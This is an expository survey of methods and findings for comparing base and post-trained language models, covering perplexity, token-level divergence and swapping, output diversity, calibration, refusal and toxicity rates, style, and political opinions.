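Chat tuning raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity by 4.06, nearly four times the reduction from moving up to 13 billion parameters. The geometric mean probability of the correct next word fell by 29%. By this measure, post-training made both 7B models much worse at predicting ordinary text. This is unsurprising because developers train chat models to produce good replies, not to predict text such as web pages and church registers.

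A single average can't show which words became harder to predict. Tjuatja and Neubig designed BehaviorBox to find groups of similar words in similar contexts on which one model does consistently better. They represented each word in its context with 768 numbers from a separate language model, Longformer, and added the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. They scaled up these two probabilities to make up 70% of the input's magnitude, so that the 768 context numbers wouldn't outweigh them. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of 770 numbers from a few learned features, here an average of 50 out of 3,000.

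Each feature picks out a group of words, such as "were" in the phrase "if you were". Tjuatja and Neubig examined up to 50 of the words that activated each feature most strongly. They kept the feature only if the median gap between the two models' probabilities was above 0.1, or if one probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a label for each group and checked it against the examples. The researchers corrected labels that were slightly wrong and discarded groups that had no clear common pattern.

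Comparing Llama-2-7B with its Chat version produced 26 features. The chat model predicted better on 17 of them, despite its much worse perplexity. Those 17 included features of narrative style, web markup, and certain grammatical constructions and phrases. The base model was better at source attributions and archive formatting. In the OLMo pair, the tuned model was better at completing set phrases such as "so much the better", while the base model was better at some individual names. In both families, the tuned model did better on conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions.

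The two results are compatible because perplexity counts every word, while the tally of features counts each group of words once, whatever its size. The base model's advantage may be spread over many words that have little in common. The same pattern would appear if tuning had made the model more confident. Raising the probability of a likely word from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.59 nats when that word occurs, but lowering the probability of a rare word from 0.01 to 0.001 loses 2.3 nats when that one does. The tuned model could then be better at completing familiar phrases and still have a worse average.

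The filter may also favour the chat model. A rise in probability from 0.6 to 0.8 passes the test for a gap above 0.1, but a fall from 0.01 to 0.005 fails both tests, even though it increases the loss by more nats than the rise reduces it. Many small drops in probability on rare words could therefore raise perplexity without producing any features.

The score of 17 to 9 also comes from one run of a method that is sensitive to its settings, so it is weaker evidence than the kinds of text involved. Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether such features predict what models write, but they compared Llama-2-13B with OLMo-2-13B rather than a base model with its tuned version. The features had linked eight words and symbols to one model or the other, and six of these were significantly more common in that model's free writing. This check would be worth repeating on a base and tuned pair, since a chat model's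 replies may differ from its predictions on someone else's prose.

### Swapping tokens between the models

None of these measurements shows whether the shifts matter. High divergence at a position might reflect only a choice between "so" and "thus". To find out, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the two models during generation and measured the effect on accuracy.

Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, which they compared with two versions trained by RLVR. One used a method called DAPO and the other came from a project called SimpleRL. SimpleRL penalises the model for moving away from its starting point and limits how far each update can raise a token's probability. DAPO has no such penalty and sets a looser limit. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), a difficult contest for secondary-school students. Each model answered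 every problem 32 times.

Meng and colleagues first scored the RL-trained models' answers in the usual way. JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It was highest at the start of an answer and rose slightly near the end, where the model states its result and stops. Numerals and mathematical operators mostly had low divergence, while common function words and words connected with reasoning often appeared at high-divergence positions. But the word alone was a poor guide to divergence. "The" was among the most frequent high-divergence tokens, yet the models barely differed at most of its occurrences.

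The figures of 83% and 98% depend partly on how the team calculated divergence. The models generated text with top-p sampling at 0.7, and the team included only the tokens that this setting allows. If both models give the same token a probability above 0.7, it is the only token left for either model and the divergence is exactly zero, even if training raised its probability from 0.75 to 0.99. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and still found sparse shifts, so that finding doesn't depend on the cut-off, although the exact percentages may.

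The RL-trained models also rarely ranked a token first if it was very unlikely under the base model. The new top token had a base probability below 0.01 at only about 5% of DAPO's high-divergence positions and almost none of SimpleRL's. This isn't true of every kind of RLVR. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applies the same test to several training methods on problems that the base model usually fails. One method, RLRT, moved tokens with a base probability below 0.001 to first place more than ten times as often as the others.

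For the swapping experiment, one model writes by default and the other can step in. At each position, a program computes both models' distributions after the text so far, and a rule decides which model supplies the next token:

$$X_t\sim\begin{cases}P_{\text{other}}(\cdot\mid X_{<t}) & \text{if } D_{\text{JS}}>\varepsilon\\ P_{\text{default}}(\cdot\mid X_{<t}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $X_t$ is the token at position $t$, $X_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 in the experiments with this model. The team also capped the number of times the other model could intervene. Once it reached that cap, the default model generated the rest of the text alone.

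In the forward version, the base model writes most of the text and the RL-trained model supplies the rest. The base model therefore continues from mostly its own text, which avoids much of the tuned model's influence on its continuations. The reverse version swaps the two models' roles.

| Test | Training method | Default writer | Tokens swapped per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
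|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL-trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL-trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL-trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
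| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL-trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer with the SimpleRL model's predictions raised the base model's AIME 2024 score from about 8% to over 25%, roughly the RL-trained model's own score. Replacing 29 tokens in the RL-trained model's answers with the base model's predictions removed the gain. DAPO improved the model much more, and reproducing its score took 280 replacements. In all cases, accuracy changed gradually as the cap on replacements rose, so no single token or small cluster was responsible.

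The RL-trained model chose about 75 tokens per answer, but the count of 38 includes only those that differed from what the base model would have chosen. Most of the changed tokens were unremarkable. In the reverse version, many of the replacements would seem interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but enough of them together made the solution go wrong.

This is strong evidence that the high-divergence positions cause the difference in accuracy, because the experiment changes the choices at those positions and leaves the other model to write the rest. It doesn't show that 38 tokens contain everything the RL-trained model learned. The rule needs both models' distributions at every position, so the RL-trained model reads the whole answer and helps to decide where a swap is worthwhile. A base model by itself has no such signal. (What this implies about whether RL added an ability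 is a separate question.)

SFT had a much broader effect. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 worked answers from a collection based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and compared the result with the DAPO version. The SFT model had high divergence at far more positions, throughout the answer and not just near its ends. It also more often favoured tokens to which the base model gave low probability. *The Imitation Game* (2026) uses Lin and colleagues' ranks and finds the same contrast on mathematics and reasoning tests. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning it uses, shifted far fewer tokens than SFT. The tokens that SFT shifted included phrasing from the training examples as well as words needed for the reasoning.

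The difference probably comes from the source of the training text. SFT trains the model to imitate answers that another model wrote, including their style, while RLVR trains it on its own attempts, which consist of tokens to which it already assigns fairly high probability. The contrast may therefore be smaller when the SFT examples resemble the base model's own writing.

### When the base model is unsure

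The base model's uncertainty helps predict where tuning would change its choice of token. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared Llama-2-70B with its Chat version on GSM8K. Where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model's choice differed more than 90% of the time. That probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the two models' choices differed.

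Part of this pattern is simple arithmetic, because if a model divides its probability among a dozen reasonable words, almost any other model is likely to rank a different one first. But this spread in probability is still a useful clue, because measuring it requires only the base model.

Fei and colleagues used this to generate text. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely token drops below a threshold, then a small tuned model supplies the next word and the base model continues. The small tuned model can often replace a large tuned one. At the shifted positions, Llama-2-70B-Chat's choice was among Llama-2-7B-Chat's top three 65% to 83% of the time, depending on the test. In the OLMo family, the range was only 38% to 47%.

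Across 11 benchmarks, Llama-2-70B averaged 33.8% and Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 42.5%. Combined, they averaged 57.9%, slightly above Llama-2-70B-Chat at 56.7%. In the Gemma 2 family, the combination scored 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for the large tuned model. The most extreme result came from a test in which the model must join the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and the tuned 2-billion-parameter model scored 4.7%, but the combination scored 86%.

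These gains exaggerate how much the few inserted words improved the base models' reasoning, because the base models had instructions but no worked examples. Gemma-2-27B solved only 6.7% of GSM8K this way, far too low to be a fair measure of its arithmetic. Much of the improvement must come from words such as "So, let's", which start the model on a step-by-step answer. A few-shot prompt might have had some of the same effect.

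The base model's uncertainty also predicts where changes occur better for some kinds of training than for others. Meng and colleagues found that SFT and SimpleRL mostly changed predictions at positions where the base model was uncertain, but that DAPO also changed many of its confident predictions. A rule that checks only uncertain positions would miss those changes, and finding them still requires the tuned model.

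## Measuring how varied and how confident the answers are

A tuned model asked the same question ten times will often give nearly the same answer each time, while its base model is more likely to give ten different answers. A test with one answer per prompt misses this difference, however many prompts it has, so researchers sample each prompt repeatedly, often between 5 and 50 times, and measure how much the answers differ. The samples can also show how confident a model is, since a model that gives one answer nine times in ten is in effect assigning it a probability of about 90%.

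### Counting different answers

The simplest method is to sort the answers into clusters and count the clusters. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, did this for Qwen3-14B and its base model on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1. A program listed the pairs of adjacent characters in each answer and put two answers in the same cluster if they shared at least 40% of their combined pairs. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters out of a possible ten, and the tuned model averaged 3.58. On 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the tuned model's answers fell into one cluster, compared with 1% for the base model.

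The gap depends a good deal on the settings. Liu cut the answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, the tuned model averaged 3.02 clusters with that limit, 7.46 with a limit of 100 tokens and 8.30 with 200. Longer answers leave more room for differences in wording, and clustering by shared characters measures wording rather than meaning. In one set of ten answers about eating watermelon seeds, every answer explained in slightly different words that the seeds pass through harmlessly. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, 40% had a single cluster when answers were grouped by shared characters, compared with 79% when Liu used an embedding model to group them by meaning.

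Qwen3-14B is also an extreme case. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 7.87 and 7.27 clusters on the same 200 questions. Tülu 3 8B averaged 9.31, only slightly below the 9.46 of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

### Entropy and the branching factor

Counting clusters requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Entropy avoids this by using the model's probabilities directly. If the model gives token $v$ a probability of $p_v$, the entropy of its next-token distribution is

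$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

Entropy, $H$, is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. $e^H$ converts it into an effective number of options. Suppose a base model gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each. Then $H=\ln 4\approx1.39$ and $e^H=4$. If the tuned model gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, $H\approx0.17$ and $e^H\approx1.18$. All four tokens are still possible, but the tuned model nearly always picks the same one.

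The branching factor applies the same idea to a whole answer. If $H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)$ is the total entropy of an $N$-token answer to prompt $x$,

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

The branching factor $B$ is the effective number of choices per token. The effective number of different answers of $N$ tokens is $B^N$, so small differences in $B$ compound quickly. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 gives about 38 answers, and one of 2.4 gives about 40 million.

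Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sampled 50 answers per prompt and averaged the entropy along them, since nobody can enumerate every possible answer. For long answers they used a substitute that takes less computation, the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the same value as the answer gets longer. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The OLMo-2 and Qwen pairs showed the same pattern, though the reduction was smallest in OLMo-2.

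The steep drop at the start fits the earlier finding that tuning changes next-token probabilities most in the first few words. Yang and colleagues suggest that openings such as "Sure" lead into predictable text that the base model could also have written. When they repeated Fei and colleagues' word-insertion experiment with Llama 3 models, most insertions came early, and the branching factor fell quickly after them.

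### Temperature, length and incoherent text

Sampling settings can hide most of this difference. Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor at a temperature of 0.6, on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Llama-3-70B scored 1.31 and its tuned version 1.28. A lower temperature narrows both models' choices, but it narrows the base model's more because they are more varied to begin with. The prompts also included five worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, which probably reduced the gap further.

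Temperature affects the accuracy comparison too. At a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, the base model answered 78.0% of these questions correctly and the tuned model 78.5%. At a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, they scored 63.5% and 75.9%. Post-training appears to add either half a point or 12 points, depending on the sampling settings, so results at several temperatures are more informative than results at one.

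Answer length can also bias the comparison, because the branching factor tends to fall as an answer goes on, in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. Tuned models usually write longer answers, so an average over whole answers includes more late, predictable positions and exaggerates the effect of tuning. Comparing the same positions in both models' answers, such as the first 50 tokens, removes this bias.

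Incoherent text is harder to deal with, because random characters would count as extremely varied on any of these measures. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, try to correct for this with the score

$$D=C\times a_n$$

A separate base model processes all $n$ answers one after another. The term $a_n$ measures, in bits per byte, how surprising the last answer is given the others, so it is low when the answers are repetitive. $C$ is a coherence term between 0 and 1, which is low if the answers are implausible even on their own, as random characters are.

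The correction only partly works. With Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, pure noise scored 0.05, variations on one answer 0.09, and a mix of several coherent answers 0.19. But a scrambled version of such a mix scored 0.29, so partly incoherent text can still count as variety. In OLMo-2 7B, the score fell at every training stage from the base model to the final one. Because pure noise scores low, it is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but rambling text from the base model may explain some of it.

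### What the lost variety consisted of

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss of variety is harmless because tuning removes poor answers and combines the content of several good ones into a single longer reply. They compared Llama-2-7B with its Chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the controversial questions, the chat replies were more alike but about eleven times as long, and they more often presented both sides. The base model usually answered either yes or no.

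For the open-ended requests, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully a chat reply covered its content. Base answers with content missing from the chat reply tended to be unhelpful. Poor prompting could partly explain this, since the base model got only the question. But when Lake and colleagues gave it the URIAL prompt, its answers became more helpful and the chat replies covered more of their content, which supports the researchers' view. However, they sampled only five base answers per question, so they could easily have missed good ideas that are rare.

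To test whether tuning merely removed errors, we can measure variety among all answers and again among the correct ones. Let $D_a$ be the average difference between pairs of answers and $D_c$ the average difference between pairs of correct answers. The share of the loss that is genuine narrowing is then

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

If tuning removed only errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before and the share would be zero.

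Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made this comparison with Olmo 3 7B in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers per prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. Genuine narrowing made up 83% of the loss of diversity on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the MBPP programming problems and under 10% on HumanEval. Both explanations are therefore partly right, to degrees that depend on the task.

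These shares are approximate. Calculating $D_c$ requires at least two correct answers to a question, so the base model's figure may be weighted towards questions it more often answers correctly. Irrelevant text after a correct answer could also count as variety. A large share can also be a small loss in absolute terms. On most of the tasks with checkable answers, the base model's correct answers amounted to only about 1.7 effectively different ones, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the tuned models.

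Counting only answers that are both good and different can reverse which model looks more varied. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They counted the different programs that ran without errors, treating two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test. By this measure the tuned models were more varied than their base models, because many more of their programs ran. But among working programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. If one model writes 8 working programs, all different, and another writes 30 with 15 different behaviours, the second is more useful to someone collecting programs, even though half of its working programs are repeats.

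Filtering for correctness doesn't test whether tuned models pack several answers into one reply. To test this, a researcher could split every reply into separate ideas, discard the bad ones and count the different good ideas each model produces in the same total number of words. If the tuned model's ideas include nearly all of the base model's, tuning has moved the variety into longer replies. If some of the base model's good ideas never appear however often the researcher samples the tuned model, tuning has suppressed them. Lake and colleagues' coverage ratings come close to this test, but they compare each base answer with a single chat reply and don't equalise length.

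Some tasks, such as writing stories, have no incorrect answers to remove. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. In Olmo 3 Think, the score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a measure of vocabulary alone would have suggested that the stories had become more varied.

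Random numbers are an even clearer case of lost variety that quality control can't explain, because no valid number is a better answer than another. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tried 100 ways of introducing the number on each of 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. The base versions of OLMo-2 7B and Tülu 3 8B gave very different distributions for different wordings. After SFT, all the wordings produced nearly the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one particular wording. Later training mostly concentrated probability further on the numbers that were already most likely.

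### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers can compute confidence from the probability the model assigns to an answer or from how often the answer recurs in repeated samples. They can also prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

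$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\left|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 90% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 right, the gap for that bin is 0.2. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence would give a perfect ECE, so a low ECE doesn't make a model useful. Studies therefore often add the Brier score, which also penalises uninformative guesses. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

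The best-known comparison of calibration before and after tuning comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites it for the claim that tuning harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Researchers can now test this claim by comparing open-weight base models with their tuned versions.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU. They ended the prompts with "Answer:" and used the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. The table gives the calibration errors.

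| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, the change in weights added 0.13 to the error and the template added another 0.03. Accuracy rose in all six pairs. With the template, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.42, which is what a model would score if it were completely certain of every answer it chose. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but complete certainty would then give an error of only about 0.21, so the figures probably cover just the chosen answer.)

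A completely certain model has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so harder tests can produce larger gaps between base and tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.07 for seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for their tuned versions. Accuracy changed by at most three points, rising in three pairs and falling in four.

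Stated confidence changes in the same direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn and asked the models for their confidence in it as a percentage. The average error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with the template. Since three of every four options were wrong, much of this error reflects a tendency to endorse a supplied answer, and it is weaker evidence of how confident the models are in answers they would have chosen. The tuned models' percentages were also 18 points higher on average when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's.

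In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence on open-ended questions by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share that fell in the largest group. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while tuned models were often overconfident.

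Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' result to their training objective. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would reduce its loss, so next-token training tends to remove such gaps. SFT uses the same kind of loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't. Consistent with this, in one set of models based on Mistral-7B, the SFT version was much better calibrated than the DPO version.

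Step-by-step reasoning changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right but many of the sampled answers differed from it. Comparing a base model's direct answers with a tuned model's reasoned ones would therefore mix the effect of tuning with the effect of reasoning.

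When tuning makes a model's answers less varied, agreement between samples can also become useless as a measure of confidence. Liu found that a tuned model's ten answers formed a single cluster on 40% of TruthfulQA questions, so agreement could not separate right answers from wrong ones there. On these questions, average token entropy did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.603, where guessing gives 0.5.

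## Measuring refusals, toxicity, opinions and style

Many of the changes people notice in a tuned model can't be checked against a correct answer. The model refuses more requests, produces less abuse and writes in a recognisable style. Researchers can still measure these changes, but they must first decide exactly what to count.

Refusals are harder to measure in base models because these models fail in ways that tuned models rarely do. If a refusal is any reply that doesn't do what the user asked, a base model that repeats the request counts as refusing. If the reply has to decline the request, someone must still decide whether "I don't know how" is enough. A workable definition needs a separate category for text that neither helps nor declines, and it must be applied the same way to both models.

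The prompts should have a natural continuation, such as the rest of a sentence or the assistant's turn in a labelled dialogue. They should also include harmless controls, because without them a model that refuses everything would look cautious rather than broken. Checking some scores by hand is also worthwhile. Maczan, who counted disclaimers in models' self-descriptions, labelled 87 replies by hand for whether they contained one, and these labels agreed almost perfectly with the judge model's.

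### Refusals in base models

Base models can refuse harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B and a chat version of each, using greedy decoding. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless ones.

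The gap between harmful and harmless requests was 45 points for the base models and 87 for the chat models, so post-training roughly doubled a gap that already existed in the base models. Without the harmless requests for comparison, the 48% might only mean that base models often open a reply with an apology.

Imitation of ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation for base models' refusals, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests and Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT's release. Ordinary web text may be enough to teach a model to refuse, since people often write that they are sorry but can't help. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later and might have learned from ChatGPT's refusals, which have been widespread on the web since late 2022. Readers of the post pointed out that Google had also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data.

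LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralising explanations. Kissane and colleagues also describe "incompetent refusals", in which a model responds that it doesn't understand or can't help. They caution that LLaMA 1 is a weak model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, so its age may not be what makes it different.

A program scored each reply by checking whether it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". Chat models typically open refusals this way, so the program could easily miss a base model's refusal in other words, such as "No, that's illegal". It could also count "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question" as a refusal. A reply that only repeated the request counted as not refusing, so the base models did not necessarily help with the other 52%. Kissane and colleagues read through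 replies as a check, but labelling each one as declining, helping or neither would give a clearer result.

The exact rate also depends heavily on the prompt. A commenter on the post reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. With Vicuna's system prompt, which introduces a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. Kissane and colleagues tested LLaMA 1 without that system prompt, and they warn against reading too much into the exact rates. The finding that base models refuse at all is more robust, and Kissane and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with having already shown it for Llama-2-7B.

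### Toxicity before and after tuning

Developers often cite toxicity rates as evidence that tuning makes a model safer, and the technical papers for Llama 2, Gemma and Phi-3 all report them. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared four Llama and Gemma pairs on 2,400 prompts. Of these, 2,000 came from RealToxicityPrompts, half picked at random and half for being severely toxic. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings from the web, which suit a base model well. The other 400 prompts concerned race, gender, age and religion. Each model generated up to 50 tokens per prompt at a temperature of 0, and a hate-speech classifier scored the output from 0 to 1. The table shows the share that scored above 0.5.

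| Model | All prompts: base | All prompts: tuned | Severe: base | Severe: tuned | Random: base | Random: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 14.0% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Toxicity fell in all four pairs, but for Llama-2 the whole improvement came from the severe prompts. Its toxic outputs fell from 152 to 78 on those prompts and rose from 68 to 72 on the other 1,400. On the 100 prompts about gender, the rate rose from 7% to 15%, but that increase is less than two standard errors and, with so many subsets, could easily be chance. The overall rate depends on the mix of prompts, and a test using only the random ones would have shown no improvement in Llama-2.

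Hawkins and colleagues used a Bayesian comparison to decide whether the differences were real. They had two objections to ordinary significance tests. With thousands of cheap outputs, even a trivial difference can become significant, and cutting the scores at 0.5 throws information away. They instead modelled the full score $y_{ij}$ of output $i$ from model $j$ as a draw from a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails:

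$$y_{ij}\sim t(\nu,\mu_j,\sigma_j)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the model's average score, $\sigma_j$ is the spread and $\nu$ sets how heavy the tails are. Starting from weak assumptions about these values, a program estimates which differences $\mu_1-\mu_2$ are plausible given the data. Hawkins and colleagues call a difference credible if the range of plausible values excludes zero, which it did for all four pairs.

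This test may reflect small changes in ordinary outputs more than changes in the few abusive ones, which matter most. Over 90% of the outputs scored below 0.5, and the test uses a heavy-tailed distribution, which treats rare extreme values as outliers with little influence on the average. The statistical model also doesn't account for both versions answering the same prompts. The table is easier to interpret, and the drop for the Gemma pairs is too large to leave much doubt.

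The reduction was also easy to undo. Hawkins and colleagues trained the tuned models further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, and Gemma-2B's from 1.1% to 8.8%, which was higher than its base model's. Llama-2-Chat's hardly changed. Comparing a base model with the developer's tuned version could therefore give a very different result from comparing it with a version that someone else has fine-tuned further.

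### Register and genre

One way to measure style is to have both models continue the same human-written text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gave models the first 500 words of passages of contemporary British English and compared their continuations with what the human author wrote next. The base models needed no instructions, but the tuned models tended to summarise the passage or answer questions in it, so they also got a system prompt asking them to continue in the same style.

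A program counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar in each text, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns. It combined them into six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber identified in 1988. One runs from involved, conversational writing to dense information, for example, and another measures how much a text resembles a narrative. The score for dimension $d$ is

$$b_d=\frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\text{SE}(i_d)}$$

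where $\overline{\Delta v_d}$ is the average difference between the human and the model continuations, and $i_d$ is the difference between the two parts of the human text. Dividing by the standard error of $i_d$ allows for the fact that people's style drifts too.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall. Its average shift was about the same size as the shift between the two parts of a human text. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on a dimension where nearly every other model referred to things more explicitly than the human authors did. The tuned Llama failed completely on some passages, which all ended up with similar scores whatever their original style. Its average therefore combines reasonable imitations with these failures, a mix that was visible only in a plot of individual texts.

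The chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from the completion version mainly in fiction, such as mystery and romance, and differed little in press and academic writing. An average over all genres would have understated the change in fiction. But the completion version had been through RLHF too, so this comparison probably misses part of what tuning did.

The system prompt also had a large effect on style. With ChatGPT's long original system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo than to its own style with the short instruction. Temperature had no systematic effect on style, although it strongly affects variety. The long prompt also changed the model's style in Czech, the other language the researchers tested, and temperature again had no systematic effect. The researchers found no base model that worked properly in Czech, so they compared base and tuned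 models only in English.

### Political opinions

Opinion surveys seem to show a clear shift to the left after tuning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on policy questions from a large US election survey. It places their answers on a scale derived from human respondents' answers, with negative scores for Democratic views. On the 2022 questions, tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. All three tuned models scored around −2.75, close to the average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. The 2024 questions gave similar results.

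The base models were mostly near the centre, but this doesn't show that they were moderate, because random answers would also average out there. They weren't answering at random, since over 85% of their usual answers stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. But they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans, so tuning had changed the consistency of the answers as well as their average.

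Some base models give no usable answers. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop Mistral Nemo because its base version always chose whichever option came first. Averaging over both orders would have made it look perfectly balanced. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and the tuned version answered "no" to all but 66. A score based on those answers would depend entirely on the wording of the survey questions.

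A test that offers only "support" and "oppose" also can't detect neutrality. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models about politicians' social media posts and let them answer "neutral" or "not sure". Tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma-3-12B, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen2.5-14B. A tuned model might choose a neutral answer when one is available and still lean left when it has to pick a side.

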